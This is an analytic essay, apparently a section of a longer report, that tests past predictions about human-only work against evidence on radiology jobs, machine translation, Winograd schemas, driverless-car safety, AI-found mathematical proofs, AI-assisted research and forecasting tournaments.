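The result is consistent with MASAI. That Swedish trial compared AI-supported radiologists with pairs of radiologists, never with the software alone, so it didn't measure how much of the benefit came from the radiologists. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment were using an unfamiliar tool on past cases, and those who work with one every day might learn when to trust it. But they would need feedback on its mistakes, which may be too rare for them to learn much from.

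### Why employment grew

The number of active radiologists in the United States has risen by about 10% since 2016, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, interviewed. A Medscape survey put their average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, as *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports. At the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models across its departments, the number of radiologists grew by 55% in nine years. (The Mayo Clinic is one of the country's leading hospital systems, so the national figure is a better guide.)

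Hinton's advice therefore turned out to be bad. Anyone who followed it in 2016 missed out on a well-paid profession that is short of staff, and the shortage would now be worse if many students had followed it.

Radiologists are still needed partly because they do much more than interpret images. They decide which scan a patient needs, supervise it, discuss the results with other doctors, teach, and sometimes carry out procedures. Gans cites an estimate by the writer Deena Mousa that diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. Hinton told Big Technology that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and became a radiologist who only interpreted scans. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really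 understand radiology".

Demand for scans also rose, and radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Hinton now argues that software that speeds up reading leads to more scans because demand is elastic, meaning that people buy more scans when they get cheaper. This is probably part of the explanation, but caseloads would have grown without AI because the American population was ageing and more people had health insurance.

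Software has also saved less time than its accuracy would suggest. Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools for detecting and prioritising findings can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which detections are real. Palmer says this is why hospitals haven't adopted many of these tools.

And a program that does well at one hospital may do worse at another. Suppose a program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 and flags those above 80. If a new X-ray machine produces slightly different images and all the scores rise by 5, the program will flag too many healthy women, even if it still ranks the mammograms correctly. Something like this happened when the British researchers ran Google's software at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases. The scores had shifted, and the threshold needed adjusting. Software can also do well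 on unfamiliar data. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes an international study that found good performance on outside cases. But a hospital can't know how well a program will work there without checking.

Payment rules protect radiologists more directly. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people with low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. An American hospital that used software alone to read scans would lose these payments, however accurate the software was.

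Liability is another reason radiologists are still needed, since it is unclear who would be responsible if software working alone missed a cancer. Mousa reports that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty program could repeat the same mistake on thousands of patients, while a careless radiologist harms only their own patients.

### What would change if the software were perfect?

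If a program could read every scan flawlessly, on any machine and for any patient, the problems with unfamiliar data and false alarms would disappear. Most of the worry about liability would too, because there would be no missed diagnoses to sue over. But a program that was better than radiologists but not perfect would still make some mistakes, and insurers would still have reason to fear mistakes on a large scale.

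Even if software read images perfectly, the payment rules would remain until lawmakers or officials changed them. If the rules exist because software makes mistakes, the reason for them would be gone. Anyone who still wanted a physician to sign the report would be making an authority claim.

Rising demand for scans protects radiologists only while each scan takes some of their time, and the less time each one takes, the more demand has to rise. In tests of DAMO RADAR, radiologists who used the software took about 31% less time to read scans, so the number of scans would have to rise by about 44% to keep the same radiologists busy reading. Offsetting the reduction in reading work in MASAI would take about 79% more mammograms, and demand for breast screening is less able to grow because health services invite women by age. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in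 population-based mammography screening* notes that several guidelines now recommend starting screening earlier and stopping later. This will increase the workload, but perhaps not by 79%.

Even perfect image-reading software would not do the rest of a radiologist's job. In their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors expected people to keep choosing which images to take, using them during procedures and deciding when to override the software. They added that other specialists might take over these tasks. Diagnosis now takes a third of radiologists' time. If software took it over, their other work would have to grow by half to keep as many of them employed, even if they kept all of these tasks.

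## Did common sense keep translation and driving in human hands?

Almost any adult can, without special training, tell which sense of a word a speaker means or judge whether there is time to turn before an oncoming car arrives. Both tasks take a lot of everyday knowledge, which people seldom notice they are using. Two well-known claims, one from 1960 about translation and one from 2004 about driving, held that machines would fail because they lacked this knowledge.

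### The box in the pen

In the 1950s many researchers hoped to build programs that would translate as well as people do, with nobody checking the result. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) called this a dream that would not come true in the foreseeable future.

In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, a French translator has to choose between "stylo" and "parc". Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make this choice, except by some trick that would fail on the next example.

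The story doesn't mention sizes, but readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that one could determine the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this was true only of intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge to the text. Reading the whole book would not help a computer that lacked this knowledge.

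When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they asked why nobody could give the machine the knowledge. He replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might do the same, but nobody had a serious proposal for making one draw the inferences a person would.

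He admitted that such sentences might be rare and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if they came up at all, a service that promised human quality would need a person to correct the output, so he recommended designing for a partnership between translator and machine from the start. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) made the stronger claim that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

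### How programs learned which pen

Bar-Hillel was right that the choice takes knowledge of the world but, like Dreyfus, he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to supply that knowledge fact by fact. Statistical learning eventually worked, although *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey that included his argument as an appendix, has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics".

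A modern translation program learns from texts that people have translated. Suppose that during training it is given an English sentence about a toddler's toys in a pen, and assigns a 70% chance to "stylo" (a writing pen) and 30% to "parc" (a playpen). The human translator wrote "parc", so the training procedure adjusts the program's weights slightly to make "parc" more likely in such a context. After many millions of these adjustments, the weights reflect a good deal about which things fit inside which, although no programmer has entered the size of anything. Language models pick up similar knowledge by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Writers rarely say that playpens are bigger than pens, but they describe children climbing out of playpens and people putting pens in their pockets, and a model that reflects the difference in size predicts both kinds of sentence better.

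Counting which words occur together would not be enough to choose the right meaning of "pen". Bar-Hillel noted that a program that worked by association would correctly choose the writing tool for "The pen was in the inkstand", then wrongly choose it again for "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words, but a language model also uses their order, so it can distinguish the container from the thing inside it.

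Current models translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. This is weak evidence on its own, because the sentence is famous and explanations of it are probably in the models' training data. A fairer test would use many lesser-known sentences of the same kind.

### The Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such a test in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the test's history. The paper's writers include people who wrote the test and one who helped to beat it.

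Levesque's best-known test sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to say what is too large. When the last word is changed to "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The examiner picks one sentence from each such pair at random, so a shortcut like choosing the nearest noun is right only half the time. People get about 95% right.

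For several years programs did little better than guessing. At the test's only competition, in 2016, the best of six entrants solved 58% of a set of similar pronoun problems. The first better-than-chance score on the schemas themselves, 57.1%, came in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Kocijan's group reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1% that November. Both groups further trained an existing language model on sentences like those in the test.

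In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that he was right, and that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense. His objection deserves more weight because he made it before machines solved the schemas.

Some of the items were flawed. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. It is easy to tell what "it" means because people repair roofs, not trees. Such associations revealed the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences most groups used. But they can't explain the result, since a program that scored 90.1% must have solved at least 209 of the other 236. Yanai Elazar and colleagues also blamed lax scoring and answers leaking into the training text, and found that scores dropped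 significantly when they corrected for these problems. Leakage is the hardest of these to rule out for today's models. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and had still not published them in 2022, so they would make a cleaner test.

Contrary to expectation, a program therefore did not need human-like common sense to solve the schemas, though the results did not establish how much common sense the winning programs had.

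### "GPT-5000"

Similar claims about language models have failed much faster. In a January 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too. LeCun believed no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, and it answered such questions correctly. Most of its training data dated from before the interview, so it probably hadn't simply read the answer. Current models also answer correctly, and can work out what happens if the object is a ball or the table stops suddenly.

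In a *New York Times* essay in March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that language models may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that there is no point in talking to John. Current models choose the right reading and can explain the difference. Chomsky's main complaint was that such programs do not explain how people know a language, and no number of correct readings would refute that.

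LeCun's broader point, that describing the physical world is easier than acting in it, is more defensible. Driving tests it directly.

### The left turn

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replicate a driver's left turn across oncoming traffic. Levy and Murnane (2005) explain in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* that a computer can replace a person at a task if someone can put the necessary information into a form it can use and express the processing as rules. A truck driver making the turn takes in the street, the pavement and the feel of the brake pedal, and relies on tacit knowledge to interpret them, so the task appeared to fail both conditions.

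They counted both hand-written rules and the equations of a trained neural network as rules, and gave the example of software that learned from past mortgages to predict which new ones would default. They thought even learned rules could not handle the left turn, "at least today".

This was a fair description at the time. In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best one got about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009.

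Laser scanners and radar met much of the first condition by turning the scene into a list of nearby objects with positions and speeds. Machine learning met much of the second. If an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second, it will arrive in four seconds, so a car that needs five seconds to turn should wait. This calculation was always easy to program. Predicting whether the oncoming driver will slow down or a pedestrian will step off the kerb is difficult, and engineers now train networks to do it from recordings of real traffic.

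A program can also learn to drive without human examples, though it may not learn the rules people expect. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes one that learned in simulation by driving among copies of itself. When it started in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes in time in 127 of 128 scenarios. It yielded to moving pedestrians 85% of the time, although its training had not rewarded this. But adding a stop line to a junction affected its yielding in only one scenario.

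Levy and Murnane's two conditions have held up better than their driving example. A trained driving program is a rule by their definition, but they underestimated how much such rules could cover.

The left turn remained difficult for self-driving vehicles for years. In 2017 John Leonard, who works on them at MIT, put it near the top of his list of challenges (Electronic Design, *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?*, 2017). Waymo's early vans hesitated so long at one left turn in Chandler, Arizona, that neighbours said they hated the vans (*Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers*).

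### The crash record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. It bases the human figure on police records for ordinary streets, then adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive and for unreported injury crashes. The table shows some of the results for crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault.

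| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. One of the largest reductions was at intersections, where drivers make most left turns across traffic.

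These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though Collision Repair Mag notes that this is based on only about 555,000 Waymo miles.

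Waymo's advantage remains when its cars are compared only with newer human-driven ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower and its property damage claims 86% lower than those for recent human-driven cars with modern safety features.

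Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, comes closest to testing the left turn itself. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the operators' written reports, and a cruder check without the model supported the result under some assumptions but not others. None of these studies counts how many turns the vehicles made, so a service that planned its routes to avoid difficult left turns would look better at them than it is.

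The injury figures also need to be corrected for empty taxis, which have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Driverless crashes injure someone less often than human crashes do, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference. Empty cars don't explain why there were fewer crashes.

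Remote workers can still help driverless cars when the software can't confidently determine how to proceed, usually by giving advice rather than steering. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 such workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if they were never idle, that is less than two minutes of a worker's time per ride. But all seven companies questioned by US Senator Edward J. Markey refused to say how often their workers intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Remote help can also do harm. One Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

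### Missed deadlines

Sceptics underestimated driverless cars, but carmakers promised them too soon. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service by 2021. In 2022 it closed the venture developing its driverless technology. General Motors planned to launch a large driverless taxi service in 2019, and stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system for private owners still needed constant human supervision in 2026.

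Bar-Hillel had described this mistake in 1960 as the "80% fallacy". People who have done 80% of a job assume the remaining 20% will take a quarter of the effort already spent, when it may take many times as much. He was writing about translation, but cars that could handle most streets on most days also took many more years to become a service without drivers. He was wrong that the last few percent would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". For more than a decade, Levy and Murnane's claim was safer to plan around than the car makers' dates, since Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020.

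### What people still do

Machines now do much of the translation that Bar-Hillel reserved for people, but whether they match professionals depends on how the two are compared. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their program matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then showed that raters who read whole documents instead of single sentences preferred the professionals' work. Language models can now process a whole document at once, which reduces the machines' disadvantage.

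Some human checking remains because errors are still possible and can do harm. US health regulations issued in 2024 required a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical documents, much as Bar-Hillel recommended. US immigration authorities, by contrast, want a person to answer for the translation of a foreign document. They require a translator to certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that he or she is competent to translate it. A better program would not by itself remove that requirement.

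In driving, the remaining limits have more to do with ability. IIHS notes that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions. Waymo's cars keep to roads the company has already mapped (Quartz (2026)). None of the five areas in its crash data gets much snow, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. The record therefore doesn't show how the cars would compare with people on an unmapped country road in a blizzard.

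One company's success does not mean that driving programs in general can handle a junction. *LaWanle* (2026) tested leading research models in simulation and found that the models it scored ran between 32% and 59% of the red lights they met. Even the best cleanly completed fewer than half of the lane changes needed before a junction.

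## Did mathematical discovery, research and forecasting stay human?

Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematical insight exceeds that of any possible machine, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Theirs is the strongest of the claims that machines are limited in principle, because it starts from a theorem rather than an impression of what machines are like.

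### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Suppose that Maria, a mathematician, is equivalent to a machine when she does arithmetic. Then some formal system F, a fixed set of axioms and rules, proves exactly those statements of arithmetic that she could ever see to be true. The argument derives a contradiction from this:

1. Let G be F's Gödel sentence, which in effect states "F does not prove G".
2. If F did prove G, it could also prove that it had done so. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G.
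3. But that is just what G states, so G is true.
4. Maria can follow these steps, so she can see that G is true.
5. F was supposed to prove everything she can see to be true, yet it does not prove G. So Maria is not equivalent to F. Since F could have been any system, she is not equivalent to any machine.

The standard reply is that steps 2 and 3 show only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. To reach G itself, Maria has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, and Lucas and Penrose give no good reason to think Maria could know it either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to a similar argument in 1960. A system that captured everything a mathematician could see to be true would be vast, and experts have misjudged much smaller ones. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving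 arithmetic from a few logical axioms he believed were sound, until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas answered that people who find a contradiction in their beliefs give something up, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But engineers can also write programs that revise their conclusions. Penrose tried to avoid requiring Maria to inspect F. He argued that she may trust her firmest mathematical beliefs, so if she supposes that she is F, she must conclude that F is sound and that G is true. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the mistake is to let Maria be certain of her own soundness, since that certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine.

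A machine can easily prove G in a slightly larger system, such as F plus the axiom that F is consistent. People may still surpass machines in some way, but Gödel's theorem doesn't show that they do. People who made the argument often also expected deep discoveries to require an insight that machines lack, and that expectation is easier to test.

### Three discoveries in 2026

At the end of 2025 that expectation still looked reasonable. Mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in an interview that December, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription.

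The first of the three discoveries concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI announced that this can happen. About 10,000 AI agents found a proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites an OpenAI estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

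Much of the method came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to layer infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combined flow blows up. But the outside force driving that flow was too rough to satisfy the terms of the prize. The agents found a way to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

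People at OpenAI also chose the problem, after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem with AI. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI benefited from Buckmaster's unpublished work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that a flow can blow up without any outside force. According to Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they computed an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one lies close to it, a strategy that experts had expected to work.

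The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. This would limit the error in a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number. For a million, the formula gives about 78,628, and the actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but made progress on the related question of what share of the zeros must lie on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude raised the proven minimum share from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* fairly described the hypothesis itself as "no closer to being solved".

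On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. By his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he combined two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him.

He gives one example. Sergei Stepanov had proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis with an argument that depends on how many times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated his argument with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain that gets longer as the problem gets bigger, with about √X links for a sum of length X, or about a thousand for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

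According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. By contrast, Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Evidence about Alpöge's part comes mainly from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, though he credits the model more than himself.

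In December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a regular way. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every operator maps some smaller flat part of the space, such as a line through the origin, into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether this also holds in Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version. An internal Claude model constructed an operator for which it does not hold. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation, and that three separate proof checkers accepted the Lean version.

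The performance claim that machines would not make major mathematical discoveries had failed by the end of 2026. People contributed a method to the first proof and expert guidance to the second, but apparently little of the argument in the third. The three proofs involved different problems and models, so they don't establish a trend toward less human contribution.

### What mathematicians say is still theirs

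Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, divides the work that follows choosing a problem into stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, publishing it and "canonicalization", which means replacing a result's first proof with the right one. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), he thinks AI is already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, while the later stages still need people. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao calls the record of AI tools at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed", but he expects them to get considerably better at it.

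The Riemann proof tested this within days. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis, but Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists later efforts to shorten or explain the proof. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which specifies the steps it still takes on trust.

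AI systems therefore did much of the drafting in a stage that Tao had said needed people. But people decided that the proof was worth explaining, directed the work, and will have to judge whether they now understand the proof. It's too early to say how good the explanations are.

Some philosophers hold that a machine's output isn't a proof until people understand it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, and must give people insight. This is a reasonable account of why mathematicians want proofs, but whether it excludes a machine's proof depends on how long and obscure that proof is. The paper on the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long, according to a December 2026 article in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, and if mathematicians can learn from it, it meets the definition no matter what produced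 it.

Tao (2026) also warned, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The problem's value to mathematicians lay mostly in the ideas they would develop while trying to solve it, since engineers already simulate fluids well without a solution. The proof's correctness does not settle whether he was right.

Mathematicians also claim credit and responsibility. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June 2026, states that both belong to people and that nobody should give them to automated systems. That is an authority claim, so a better theorem prover doesn't refute it. One of the declaration's writers, David Holmes, points out that authorship has traditionally combined several roles, including having the idea, answering questions about it and being embarrassed by a mistake.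 A model can now fill the first of these roles, and to some extent the second. The Clay Institute has not decided whether a proof found with AI can win its prize, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

### Does choosing what to work on stay human?

Most research lacks the precise statement and clear test of success that a famous problem has. Many scientists expect that deciding which questions are worth asking will remain their job after machines can answer them. AI companies are a good source of evidence on this because they use their own models heavily.

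In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

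These rates cover tasks that researchers had decided were worth doing and chose to hand over to the agents. The doubling understates the agents' improvement if researchers delegated harder tasks as the agents got better, and overstates it if researchers learned which tasks suited the agents.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR had already shown that it would challenge the company. In May, it rejected part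 of Anthropic's earlier case about automated research because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions (METR, 2026).

Even when work on well-specified tasks gets faster, someone still has to specify them. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If both kinds of work are necessary and only the coding gets faster, her output can at most double, even if the coding takes no time. In the discussion of an essay on Anthropic by Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, one participant said that in product development his team could similarly test ideas more quickly, but about the same share of them turned out to be good. That is one person's impression, and a team that tests twice as many ideas at the same success rate still finds twice as many good ones.

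The mathematical results give some support to the claim that humans still choose what to pursue. The Clay Institute picked its problems in 2000, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI tried Navier–Stokes because of a rumour. But choosing the most famous problems in mathematics takes little judgment. Models also made many smaller choices about what to try next, and an expert found some of them astonishing, such as the length of the chain of theta lifts.

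A fair test would give researchers and models the same budget, let each choose its own projects, and have judges compare the results some years later without knowing who had chosen what. Neither company's figures come from a test like this. The claim has held so far, but it may have held because people kept the choice for themselves, not because they are better at it. It is also unclear whether scientists are good at choosing. Reliable intuition is hard to develop when they often wait years to learn whether a question was worth asking and rarely learn what would have come of the questions they passed over.

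### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is easier to score because the event either happens or doesn't. It was also reasonable to expect people to keep an advantage there, since news is ambiguous and many questions have no close precedent.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. The professionals have strong records on the site, and the bots can't see their forecasts. In spring 2026 the two groups had 99 questions in common, on subjects from elections to Tesla's deliveries. Metaculus compared the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of ten professionals.

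The score depends on the probability each team gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't, the bots gave the actual outcome 30% and the professionals gave it 20%, so the bots score about +41.

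| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% lower.

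Each tournament has only about a hundred questions, so luck affects the scores considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the second quarter of 2025 ran from −28.63 to −11.41, so the professionals clearly won. For spring 2026 it ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is compatible with a small advantage for either side. Metaculus notes that the first four scores show no clear trend and that the bots' true score might have been −15 throughout. The apparent decline in early 2025 may therefore have been noise, but the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to dismiss as chance.

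Although the two teams were near parity, nine of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every bot in spring 2026. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, and combining several good bots closed more of the gap. The bots' builders also contributed by designing how their programs searched for news and combined forecasts from different models. For the first time, none of the simple bots that Metaculus runs itself finished in the top ten.

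The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people whom researchers selected for exceptional accuracy in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which makes the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably reached the superforecasters' level. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

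ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about how a published series, such as a share price, will move. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, which the institute considers a better test of judgment. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions under its own name. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

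Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. It has an obvious interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are good. The superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, a method it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. ForecastBench also doesn't compare AI with superforecasters at their best, because its superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers, and randomised research had found that teams forecast better than individuals.

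The company also suspects that some systems just copy market prices. In earlier results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system that copies a good market will look like a good forecaster without adding any information beyond the market price. This could explain success on market questions, but not on most dataset questions, which have no market price to copy. Superforecasters have a different disadvantage on dataset questions, because it helps to look up large amounts of data.

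Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US central bank decisions as evidence that people can still do better than AI. The AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on those decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100% when market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the bank cut rates. On the Metaculus scale, moving from 92% to 100% gains about 8 points if the event happens and loses an unlimited number if it doesn't, so one correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of skill. The superforecasters' longer record is better evidence, though it covers only one kind of decision.

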